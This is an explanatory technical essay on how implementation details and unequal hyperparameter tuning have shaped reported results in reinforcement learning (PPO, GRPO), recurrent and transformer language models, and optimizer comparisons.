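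A policy with one weight w chooses the first of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), so at w = 0 the choice is even. If the first action has an advantage of 1, the gradient of r·A there is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step takes w to 0.25 and the probability to 0.56, so r is 1.12, below the clipping limit of 1.2. With a learning rate of 5, the step takes w to 2.5 and the probability to 0.92, so r is 1.85. The KL divergence is then 0.64, about nine times the limit of 0.07 that TRPO used on Humanoid. The clip now makes the gradient for this record zero, so the record stops pushing the policy further but does not move the policy back toward the old one.

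The distance moved therefore depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the steepness of the objective. Engstrom and colleagues measured this on Humanoid and found that the largest ratio in each update regularly exceeded the supposed maximum of 1+ε in both PPO and PPO-M. The average KL divergence still stayed small in both, at least with well-tuned settings. It tended to rise during training in PPO-M, but in PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both use the same clip, so this difference must come from the code-level optimizations. One obvious candidate is PPO's falling learning rate, which shortens the later steps.

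This also fits the collapse of PPO with a large policy network in Henderson and colleagues' experiments. An algorithm that really bounded its updates would not have moved the policy so far.

People could have worked this out without an experiment. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2017 that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at r = 1, but for three years people did not conclude that something else must be keeping the policy close to the previous one.

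Engstrom and colleagues then removed the clip but kept the probability ratio, and searched for the best code-level optimizations and learning rates. This version scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, compared with 3292, 2513 and 806 for full PPO. Its score was about 13% lower on Walker2d, and the confidence intervals overlap on the other two tasks. The best policy learning rate was 5 to 7.5 times lower without the clip than with it. The 2017 test removed the clip without searching for a new learning rate, so its score of −0.39 probably reflects a learning rate that was too high for training without the clip. The choice of tasks could also explain part of the difference, because the 2020 experiment did not include HalfCheetah, where the unclipped version failed worst in 2017.

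### Fifty choices and 250,000 agents

Engstrom and colleagues left five of the nine features untested. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (On-policy methods, such as PPO and TRPO, learn from data that the current or a very recent policy produced.) The team built one program in which they could vary more than 50 choices, and used it to train more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots.

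When they drew all 50 choices at random, the agents learned almost nothing. One setting of the wrong scale is enough to ruin a run, and among 50 random settings at least one usually has the wrong scale. So they sorted the choices into eight groups, drew random values within one group at a time, and kept everything else near the PPO defaults. For each value of a choice they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a person would get from trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

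The most surprising result was that making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller at initialization raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. With weights this small, the agent's first actions hardly depend on what it observes. Research papers rarely mention this choice. The earlier ablation had treated orthogonal weights and layer scaling as one feature, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the scale of the last layer matters a great deal and the scheme for drawing the weights mostly does not.

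Observation normalization, one of the five features that the earlier ablation omitted, was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Gradient clipping helped slightly. Value clipping made results worse at every threshold, so it was probably hurting performance in the standard code and in the implementations that copied it.

The two studies disagree about value normalization and learning rate decay. A form of value normalization helped on Walker2d in Engstrom and colleagues' study but hurt there in the larger study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who suggest that switching off value clipping could explain the difference. They are not sure why the scale of the value network's outputs matters so much. Lowering the learning rate during training was important in the first study, but in the second it gave only small gains except on the Ant robot, where it added 15%. The second study scored agents by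 their average performance over the whole of training, which would tend to hide the benefit of smaller steps near the end.

The larger study's results are more favorable to the PPO algorithm itself. PPO's objective performed best on four of the five robots, ahead of the plain policy gradient and several alternatives, though the comparison did not include TRPO. The plain policy gradient did badly even though the researchers also varied the learning rate. They conclude that some mechanism for keeping the policy close to the one that produced the records is crucial. Clipping is one of several such mechanisms, so their conclusion is compatible with the experiment without clipping, which still kept the probability ratio and took much smaller steps.

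### Language models and an inherited line of code

Since 2017, PPO has moved from robots to language models, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

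OpenAI used RLHF with PPO to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the results in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They listed over 20 implementation details they considered important and trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, using four seeds for each size. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the summaries from their best 6.9-billion model better than human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

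Some of the details follow from the algorithm. Dropout must be off because it changes the model's probabilities at random from one evaluation to the next, so the ratio r is not 1 even before the first update. The 2017 paper listed TRPO's incompatibility with dropout among the drawbacks that PPO was meant to overcome. Others concern how a text ends. The reward model's score is valid only at the marker that ends a text, so the code gives a fixed score of −1 to any summary without it. If the code also uses that marker as padding for short texts, the model never learns to stop.

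Huang and colleagues had to guess at several of OpenAI's choices, and found that the original paper and the original code gave different formulas for the starting weights. They also ran an ablation on one detail, reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each small batch. Whitening lowered the share of summaries preferred by the judge, GPT-3.5, but it also shortened them, and at equal length the two versions performed about the same. So the effect came mostly through length, and GPT-3.5 may simply favor longer summaries. They give reasons for the other details, some of them very good, but don't measure what each contributes.

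Two of the runs with the smallest model achieved higher reward than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time because the model had started running words together without spaces.

The next algorithm in this line dropped the value network, which for a language model is about as large as the model itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has the model write a group of answers to each question. The advantage of an answer with reward R is

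A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, and averages the result over the tokens of each answer. DeepSeek used it to train reasoning models whose answers grew longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the models were learning to reflect.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that part of the growth could come from the averaging. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, averaging gives each token of the short answer a penalty of 0.01 and each token of the long one only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dividing by the standard deviation causes another bias, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. With eight answers and a reward of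 1 for a correct one, it multiplies the advantages by 2 if four answers are right and by about 3 if only one is.

All five public PPO programs for language models that the researchers examined used the same averaging, although it isn't in PPO's formula and some of the programs were older than GRPO. The researchers suspect that it came from pretraining code. In pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, every sequence has the same length, so dividing by the length only rescales the loss. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the division changes what the model learns.

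They removed both divisions, replacing the length with a constant, and called the result Dr. GRPO. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, answers grew less and wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the averaging lengthens answers, though answers still grew somewhat without it.

The paper also shows that the gain attributed to reinforcement learning can depend on the baseline's prompt. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen math model of the same size averaged 7.9% on five tests with DeepSeek's prompt template and 33.1% with no template. After training on a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% either way. The measured gain is therefore about 32 points if the baseline uses the template and about 7 if it doesn't.

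### Repairs and disagreements since then

The length bias also appears in other models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers became much longer than right ones during GRPO training of a newer Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. But some conclusions reached with GRPO don't depend on the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the corrected version of GRPO and found the same trends.

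The division by the standard deviation is more controversial. *What Broke & Why* treats it as a flaw to repair, while *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) notes that practitioners have repeatedly found that it stabilizes training, though no one had explained why in theory. Both could be right, since the division may weight questions badly and also keep the updates to a manageable size. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists several other repairs to the division and the clip, including one method that removes both the normalization and the ratio.

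In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2020 question of which part of the algorithm matters, this time for GRPO. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school math problems and removed one part of the algorithm at a time. The table gives the average accuracy on five English math tests.

| Version | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
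|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| Without ratio and clip | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| Also without comparison to the group | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

Removing the ratio and the clip did not hurt performance on these tests. Gaps of a point or less are too small to show an improvement, since confirming them could take hundreds of runs by the sample-size formula in the previous section. On two Chinese math tests, the simpler version was ahead by more than 3 points for both Qwen models and behind by a similar amount for Llama. The comparison to the group matters more, by about 6 to 7 points for the larger Qwen model.

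The clip might have little or no effect here because r is 1 at the first step on each batch of answers. If the program takes only one step per batch, the clip never changes the update, and if it takes a few very small steps, the clip seldom does. A pretrained language model also needs much less change than a robot policy that starts from random weights.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from TRPO's 2015 guarantee and, like TRPO, explicitly limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, but with the two policies in the opposite order.

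### What the ablations settled

What researchers understood least about PPO was which part of it produced the gain over TRPO. They had said in advance that it was clipping, and an ablation seemed to prove it, but they were mostly wrong. More seeds would not have exposed the mistake, because the 2017 gap between 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or a penalty was far too large to be noise. The ablation kept the other implementation details fixed, so it could not show how much they contributed.

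The later ablations replaced that belief with several more specific ones that an engineer can use. Removing the clip should do little harm if she also lowers the learning rate severalfold, a large last layer in the policy network should slow learning on a complicated robot, and averaging a loss over tokens should favor long wrong answers. The token-averaging effect is the best understood, because it follows from the formula and the experiments agree with it. The last-layer effect is reliable and has a plausible explanation. Value normalization has no consistent effect. It helps on one robot and hurts on another, and two careful studies report conflicting results on Walker2d.

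These answers also hold only near a PPO setup that already works. Andrychowicz and colleagues had to keep most choices at their defaults for agents to learn at all, so their results describe changes to a good PPO program, not the contribution of each part in general. For the same reason, the results transfer only partly to language models. Advice about a robot's observations and first actions has no obvious counterpart there. The bias in the averaged loss, in turn, could hardly have appeared on the robots, because PPO there averages over batches with a fixed number of time steps and not over each episode separately.

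## Recurrent language models: an old baseline wins once it is tuned

Most of PPO's lead over TRPO came from code that the PPO paper hardly mentioned. A new method can also take the lead because researchers tune it carefully but copy the baseline's score from an older paper. In 2016 two new designs for language models beat the published scores of the LSTM, a network from 1997. A year later two groups tuned the LSTM properly, and it beat both new designs.

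### Next-word prediction and perplexity

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Researchers score it on unseen text by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ) )

where N is the number of words in the test text and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before reading it. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, the same as a blind choice among 60 equally likely words. Lower is better.

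The usual test was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of Wall Street Journal articles reduced to a vocabulary of 10,000 words, without capitals or punctuation. Large networks easily overfit a text this small, learning its particular sentences instead of general patterns. Regularization, which includes dropout and other measures against overfitting, therefore matters a great deal.

The models of the time were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a state, a list of numbers, from each word to the next. The cell is the formula that updates the state. In the LSTM (long short-term memory), its central line is

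cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ jₜ

Here c is the memory, j is new content computed from the current word and the previous output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes them at every word. If the forget gate f stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored value remains after 100 words, but if it stays at 0.9, almost nothing remains.

### Two rivals from 2016

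*Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016) describes a cell that processes each word in several steps before moving to the next. Its authors trained versions with one to ten steps, using the same number of weights and the same hyperparameters, and the score improved with the number of steps. They then lowered the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for the best version only, and it reached a test perplexity of 65.4. They named a published LSTM as the directly comparable baseline and wrote that it differed only in architecture and size.

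The second rival was a cell found by automated search. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a controller network to write descriptions of cells. For each node in a small tree of calculations, the controller chose how to combine two inputs (add or multiply) and which of four functions to apply to the result. The program then trained a network with each cell for 35 epochs. The controller learned by policy gradient, with a higher reward for lower perplexity.

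The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, with all other hyperparameters fixed. Zoph and Le then ran a grid search over the best cell's learning rate, starting weights, dropout rates and learning-rate schedule. The cell reached 64.0 with 25 million weights and 62.4 with 54 million. The second score was 3.6 points better than the 66.0 they listed for the highway network. The LSTM scores they compared it with, from 82.7 down to 68.5, all came from earlier papers.

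### One tuner for every cell

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the LSTM, the highway network and the searched cell in the same way, using Google's black-box tuner, Vizier. Vizier uses only the settings it has tried and their scores. It fits a statistical model to these results and next tries the settings with the largest expected improvement. It tuned six hyperparameters: the learning rate, the weight decay, three dropout rates and the share of the weights given to the word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). Deep LSTMs had a seventh, the dropout rate between layers.

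Every network had a budget of either 10 million or 24 million weights. The table gives test perplexities on the Penn Treebank and on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice as large.

| Cell | Treebank, 10M | Treebank, 24M | Wikitext-2, 10M | Wikitext-2, 24M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 layer | 59.6 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 60.1 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| Highway network, 5 steps | 63.5 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
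| Searched cell, 1 layer | 62.7 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 69.8 |

An LSTM with 10 million weights scored 59.6 (lower is better), beating the published scores of a highway network with 24 million weights (65.4) and a cell found by architecture search with 54 million (62.4). Tuning also improved the other two models. The highway network did better with 10 million weights than it had with 24 million in the original paper, and the searched cell improved from 64.0 to 59.7 at almost the same size. On Wikitext-2, the LSTM scored about 10 points better than the highway network at both sizes.

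Differences were smaller on a third dataset, where the models predict the next character instead of the next word. The LSTM and the highway network performed equally well and the cell found by architecture search did worse, but Melis and colleagues could train for only 14 epochs, about a tenth as many as in the highway network's original training.

They also warn that their setup may somehow favor LSTMs, though they think it more likely that the highway network's developers had already tuned it more than anybody had tuned the LSTM, which is hard to avoid while developing a model. There is some reason to take the warning seriously, since their highway network took five steps per word and the published one took ten. Switching it to another form of dropout improved its Treebank score at 24 million weights from 62.2 to 61.0, so the common setup was not ideal for it. It was still 2.7 points behind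 the LSTM. But even a tie would show that the lead of several points published in 2016 did not come from the new cells.

### Why the gain was not luck

Trying many settings and keeping the best result partly selects for lucky runs. Melis and colleagues checked for this by retraining the best networks from scratch with new seeds. Results varied by about 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and almost as much when only hardware rounding differed and the seed was fixed. They considered a gap of 1.0 robust.

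Luck in selecting the best settings could have contributed an estimated 1.3 points at most. If 1,500 settings were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the best would beat the average by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 1.3 points. In the reruns, the tuner's best validation scores were only about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. The 10-million-weight LSTM beat the published rivals by 5.8 and 2.8 points. The rivals went through the same tuner, so any luck from selection helped them too.

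Experiments on Wikitext-2 measure the effect of tuning directly. Earlier papers had evaluated models on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did the same with their one-layer LSTM of 10 million weights, it scored 83.2. When they tuned it on Wikitext-2 itself, it scored 69.1. The cell and the number of weights were the same, and the 14-point difference is about 28 times the variation between reruns.

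The tuner also found settings that researchers could not easily have found by hand. Near the best settings, most combinations scored within 3.0 points of the best one, but scores worsened quickly further away. Melis and colleagues estimated that a grid search with five values per hyperparameter would take nearly 8,000 trials to get within 3.0 points of what the tuner found in about 1,500. They calculated this as 6⁵, but five values for each of six hyperparameters make 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, so the tuner's advantage is larger than they claim. A grid this coarse can miss the best score by up to 3 points, almost as much as the 3.6-point gain Zoph and Le reported.

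### The LSTM tuned by hand

That same summer, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) reported a similar result with settings found by trial and error instead of an automatic tuner. Its three-layer LSTM used the standard cell, had 24 million weights and scored 57.3 on the Penn Treebank. A version with 33 million weights scored 65.8 on Wikitext-2, where the best result from Melis and colleagues was 65.9.

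Their main addition was weight dropping, which switches off a random half of the weights that carry the state from one word to the next and keeps the same ones off throughout each training sequence. They also averaged the weights from the later part of training instead of keeping only the final weights. The table shows how removing individual parts changed the Penn Treebank score.

| Version | Test perplexity |
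|---|---|
| Full recipe | 57.3 |
| Without weight dropping | 68.9 |
| With word vectors as large as the hidden layer | 65.6 |
| Without weight averaging | 63.7 |
| Without dropout on whole words | 62.7 |
| Without weight decay | 61.0 |

Without weight dropping, this LSTM would have scored worse than both rivals from 2016, so the published gap between the LSTM and the newer cells was smaller than the effect of one regularization method. But the loss from removing each part does not measure that part's share of the improvement. Including three smaller ablations that the table omits, the losses add up to 41.5 points, about twice the gap between this LSTM and a well-known one from 2014 that scored 78.4. The parts' effects overlap, and Merity and colleagues did not retune the rest of the recipe after removing one. They also did not try weight dropping on the rival cells, so their paper shows that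 the old baseline was undertuned but leaves open which cell is best.

The two groups used different optimizers and different code, so a quirk of one program is unlikely to explain the LSTM's success. Settings that Vizier found for the Penn Treebank did badly on Wikitext-2, but Merity and colleagues did well on both datasets with almost the same hyperparameters, so whether tuning carries over seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

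Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) showed in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that plain LSTMs can also predict characters well. With coarse tuning, theirs got 1.175 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, compared with 1.214 for the searched cell. (Bits per character is the average of −log₂ p over the characters, so lower is better.) On the character dataset where the LSTM tuned by Vizier had stopped at 1.30, theirs reached 1.232 at almost the same size after 50 epochs instead of 14, so Vizier's large tuning budget had not made up for short training.

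They also trained 200 networks, using a faster relative of the LSTM, with random hyperparameters and used a statistical model to estimate which hyperparameters mattered. Three dropout rates mattered most, while the number and sizes of the layers mattered relatively little.

### What the searched cell's defeat means

Zoph and Le's controller evaluated ten times as many cells as Vizier needed trials to tune an LSTM, and the cell it found still did worse than the tuned LSTM. The way they ran the search helps explain this. They fixed every other hyperparameter, so the search favored the cell that best suited those settings, and a cell that needed more dropout would look worse than it was. They then ran a grid search only on the winner. On the Penn Treebank word test, the LSTM had neither the search nor the grid search, so the comparison mixed the effect of the cell with the effect of tuning.

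After equal tuning, the searched cell with 24 million weights was level with the one-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank and 1.4 points behind the best LSTM. It was further behind on Wikitext-2, and Melis and colleagues suspect the search had overfitted to the Penn Treebank, though they say they would need to test deeper versions of the cell to be sure.

One result supports the new cell. Zoph and Le put it into Google's translation system, which engineers had tuned for LSTMs, and without further tuning it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by 0.5. Because the tuning favored the LSTM, the gain can't be explained by the new cell having been tuned more. But this was a single comparison, and they did not report how much the score varies between runs.

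The defeat is also weak evidence about machine design in general, because later searches did much better. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) reports a cell that beat Zoph and Le's by more than 6 points. The search took about 10 hours on one graphics processor and used over 1,000 times less computation than theirs. *Efficient Novelty-Driven Neural Architecture Search* (2019) lists 55.7 for a cell from another search method, DARTS, and 57.4 for its own best cell. The DARTS cell is 1.6 points ahead of the hand-tuned LSTM, more than reruns would explain. But Merity and colleagues had written that a finer search over their hyperparameters would probably improve their 57.3, so unequal tuning could affect these comparisons too.

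### Transformers under one fixed recipe

Since then, most language models have been transformers, which process all the words of a passage in parallel. For each word, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted average of information from other words. Researchers have proposed many modifications to the transformer, but few have caught on.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt about 50 transformer variants in one codebase at Google. They started from a transformer with 223 million weights and kept the hyperparameters fixed. They measured each model's loss on held-out text, then tested it on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. To estimate noise, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each variant. In those runs, the baseline's loss was 2.182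 with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Only 15 of the 51 variants in the results table finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline, and five of those improved on it by 0.011 or less, which is hard to distinguish from noise with one full run each. The clear improvements were mostly small changes (such as a different activation function), variants that used more weights or computation, or methods developed in the same codebase. The researchers suspect that gains depend on implementation details that don't carry over to other codebases. They had asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied said the implementations were correct.

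The table includes another machine-designed network, the Evolved Transformer, found by an evolutionary search that started from the ordinary transformer. Its final loss was higher than the baseline's (1.863 against 1.838) and its summarization score was lower (10.76 against 17.78), but it did slightly better on language understanding and question answering.

Narang and colleagues did not tune each variant, arguing that a truly useful improvement should work without special hyperparameters. That is a sensible requirement for an engineer who wants to add a change to an existing training recipe, but it is a poor way to find out which design is best, because the recipe was developed around the baseline. In their one tuning experiment, they tried 25 configurations of a variant called the Universal Transformer. Two beat its first result, and the loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the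 baseline's. Vizier had needed about 1,500 trials to tune an LSTM, so 25 configurations are weak evidence that tuning could not have closed the gap.

Still, the fixed recipe was good at finding changes that lasted. Gated activation functions, including SwiGLU, and a simplified normalization called RMSNorm both lowered the loss and later became standard in widely used language models, though the study itself may have encouraged their adoption.

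### A re-test in 2026

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights and, for some methods, 3 billion, and scored them by average accuracy on 12 tests. They used the same recipe throughout and did not tune it for individual methods, so this study also does not compare methods after equal tuning.

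Three runs of the smaller baseline had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Judged against that variation, six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no detectable difference. To account for false positives from testing 19 methods, Zhao and colleagues multiplied each p-value by 19, and two improvements remained significant. These were Softpick (+0.9 points), which sets to zero any attention weight below an equal share, and HybridNorm (+0.7 points), which moves one of the normalization steps.

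Even these two are less certain than they look. The test treats the baseline's standard deviation as known, but three runs give a poor estimate of it, and HybridNorm had only one run. A t-test that accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate gives HybridNorm a p-value of about 0.11 before any correction for multiple comparisons. Softpick had three runs and a t-test p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19 to make that correction.

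At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds, always between steps 2,800 and 3,500. But the seven other promising methods that the team trained at this size all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, so the paper's title is more pessimistic than its results. The baseline had only one run at this size, and if that run scored unusually low, all seven methods would look better than they are. But if the spread between runs is about the same at both sizes, that run would have to be more than four standard deviations below the mean to explain even the smallest gain.

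The negative results also need careful interpretation. A method called HyperConnections hurt accuracy at the smaller size and diverged at the larger one, but the team left out part of the original design because their shared code could not support it. The method's inventors had reported success with a far larger model.

The choice of score matters too. Replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Narang and colleagues had relied heavily on loss because they had found that it predicted performance on their three downstream tasks fairly well.

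### Who got the credit

The 2016 papers credited their gains over the LSTM to their new cells, but this was mostly wrong. The LSTM baseline lacked regularization and a proper hyperparameter search, both of which were available at the time. Merity and colleagues showed this without an automated tuner.

The researchers knew that tuning matters. Zoph and Le ran a grid search for their own cell, and in the character test they trained an LSTM themselves to have a fair baseline. But they seem not to have known that tuning could change a result by more than the gains they were reporting. As with PPO, they would not have learned this from reruns with new seeds.

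For transformers, it is harder to tell whether an improvement comes from the design or the tuning, mainly because tuning takes so much compute. One run of Zhao and colleagues' smaller model takes about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerators. Giving a single modification the 1,500 trials that Vizier used on an LSTM would take that machine 2.7 years, and tuning the baseline equally would take another 2.7. Researchers therefore compare designs using the same training settings, and when a modification fails they often cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the settings did not suit it.

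## Optimizer comparisons: the tuning budget decides the ranking

Unequal tuning can distort comparisons of optimizers as easily as comparisons of language models. But some optimizers contain others as special cases, and if both are fully tuned, the more general one should do at least as well. Several published rankings contradicted this.

### Gradient descent, momentum and Adam

The update in the first section, w_new = w_old − η · g, is gradient descent, usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because each batch is a random sample of the data. SGD makes slow progress when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second. Training diverges along the first if η exceeds 2. With η = 1, the first weight reaches its minimum in one step, but the second still has 37%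 of its distance to cover after 1,000 steps.

Momentum adds up past gradients, with older ones counting less:

u_new = γ · u_old + g
w_new = w_old − η · u_new

If the gradient stays the same, u grows to g/(1 − γ), so with the common value γ = 0.9 the steps become ten times as long. If the gradient changes sign at every step, the terms mostly cancel.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

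m_new = β₁ · m_old + (1 − β₁) · g
v_new = β₂ · v_old + (1 − β₂) · g²
w_new = w_old − α · m_new / (√v_new + ε)

(It also rescales the early steps, because both averages start at zero.) Here α is the learning rate, and √v is the typical size of the weight's recent gradients. Dividing by √v makes a weight with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients. Methods that do this, including RMSProp, are called adaptive. The constant ε prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸.

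### How Adam can imitate momentum

If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam stops adapting the step size to each weight. The update becomes (α/ε) · m. With β₁ = γ, m is (1 − γ) · u, so setting α = εη/(1 − γ) reproduces momentum. The table shows the step sizes for two weights whose gradients stay at 10 and 0.01, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 for momentum.

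| Gradient | Momentum | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸, α = 0.001 | Adam, ε = 1,000, α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Momentum in turn becomes SGD when γ = 0. So a perfectly tuned Adam can't do worse than a perfectly tuned momentum, which can't do worse than a perfectly tuned SGD, by any measure of success. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) call these inclusion relationships in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*. They acknowledge that these might be useless in practice, because the settings that let Adam match momentum could be too hard to find. Few people would think of trying a learning rate of 1,000 for Adam, which is a million times a typical one.

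### Rankings that changed with the search space

Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than SGD on every task they tried, and many people concluded that adaptive methods generalize worse. Choi and colleagues used the original code to rerun one of these experiments, which trained an image classifier. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as Wilson and colleagues had, Adam and RMSProp again did worse. When they also tuned momentum's γ and the ε of the adaptive methods, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error.

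The final search range for Adam's ε in this experiment ran from a million to ten billion. At such large values, Adam is nearly equivalent to SGD with momentum. The tie therefore refutes the claim that Adam must do worse, but it is not evidence that scaling each weight's update separately helps on this task.

They also reran two comparisons from a 2019 benchmark. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam lost to momentum on an image classifier, and SGD slightly beat both Adam and momentum on an LSTM that predicts the text of *War and Peace* one character at a time. When they tuned all the optimizers' hyperparameters, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks.

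In their main experiments, on four other tasks, no optimizer did worse than any of its special cases by more than the error bars. The choice of optimizer mattered little on one small image dataset, but on a transformer language model Adam reached the target error in 60% of the steps momentum needed. The best values of ε across the four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude.

With good search ranges, Choi and colleagues found useful settings within an ordinary budget of 10 to 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task. They had chosen those ranges by running earlier trials, sometimes twice, so the true tuning budget was larger. They say the effort behind those choices is hard to quantify. Without good ranges, 100 trials spread over twenty orders of magnitude of ε might have found much worse settings.

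### Fifteen optimizers, four tuning budgets

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, ran a much broader comparison. They listed more than a hundred published optimizers and tested fifteen popular ones on eight problems, mostly small image and text tasks. For each optimizer and problem, they tried four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets: one run with default settings, or 25, 50 or 75 runs with random settings. They tuned with one seed and then reran the best setting with ten. The benchmark took 53,760 runs.

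No optimizer won on every problem, and rankings changed with the budget and the schedule, although the broad trends held. Tuning for 50 runs improved results by a median of about 3.4% over the defaults, and tuning for 75 runs with one of the schedules improved them by about 5.2%. Trying several optimizers with default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as tuning a single one. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that newer methods did not consistently beat Adam, and that the differences between optimizers resembled those from retuning or rerunning a single method.

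Schmidt and colleagues found that a variant of momentum often beat Adam on image classification, but they tuned Adam's learning rate and two β values and left ε fixed. That version of Adam cannot imitate momentum, so the algebra does not apply to it, and the result need not conflict with those of Choi and colleagues. Schmidt and colleagues point this out, and treat Adam with a tunable ε as a different optimizer that is more powerful but harder to tune.

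The two studies also address different tuning budgets. An engineer who can run hundreds of trials should probably follow Choi and colleagues and tune everything. But someone limited to a few runs needs to know which optimizer works without tuning, so *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) proposes counting the search effort as part of an optimizer's performance.

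### The expected best of n trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for how much a method's best score rises with the number of settings tried. Suppose a researcher draws n hyperparameter settings at random, trains with each and keeps the best validation score. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ, and the expected best is

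E[best of n] = Σ v · ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ )

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Researchers can estimate the probabilities from the trials they have already run. If three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, the estimated expected best is 70 for one trial, 74.4 for two and 78.6 for five.

Suppose two methods are equally good. Across random hyperparameter settings, both have normally distributed scores with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries 5 settings of the baseline and 50 of her new method. The expected best score is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for the baseline and 2.25 above it for the new method, or 91.16% and 92.25%, so the new method appears about 1.1 points better. It comes out ahead 91% of the time, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to the new method.

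Rerunning each method's best setting with new seeds may not expose the mistake. If the scores differ because some settings really are better, the new method's best setting will keep its lead in every rerun. The lead would disappear only if the baseline got another 45 trials, as happened to the LSTM's rivals in the previous section.

The formula also shows where rankings reverse. *Show Your Work* compares a simple statistical classifier with a neural network on judging the sentiment of film reviews, using 50 random settings for each. The simple classifier has the higher expected score for budgets up to about 10 trials, and the neural network has the higher score after that. The paper also compares keeping a pretrained language model's word vectors fixed with continuing to train them. Fixed vectors do better at budgets of about 6 hours to a day, and further training does better at 10 days.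 Each ranking is correct for its budget, but a paper that reports only the best scores doesn't show what the budget was.

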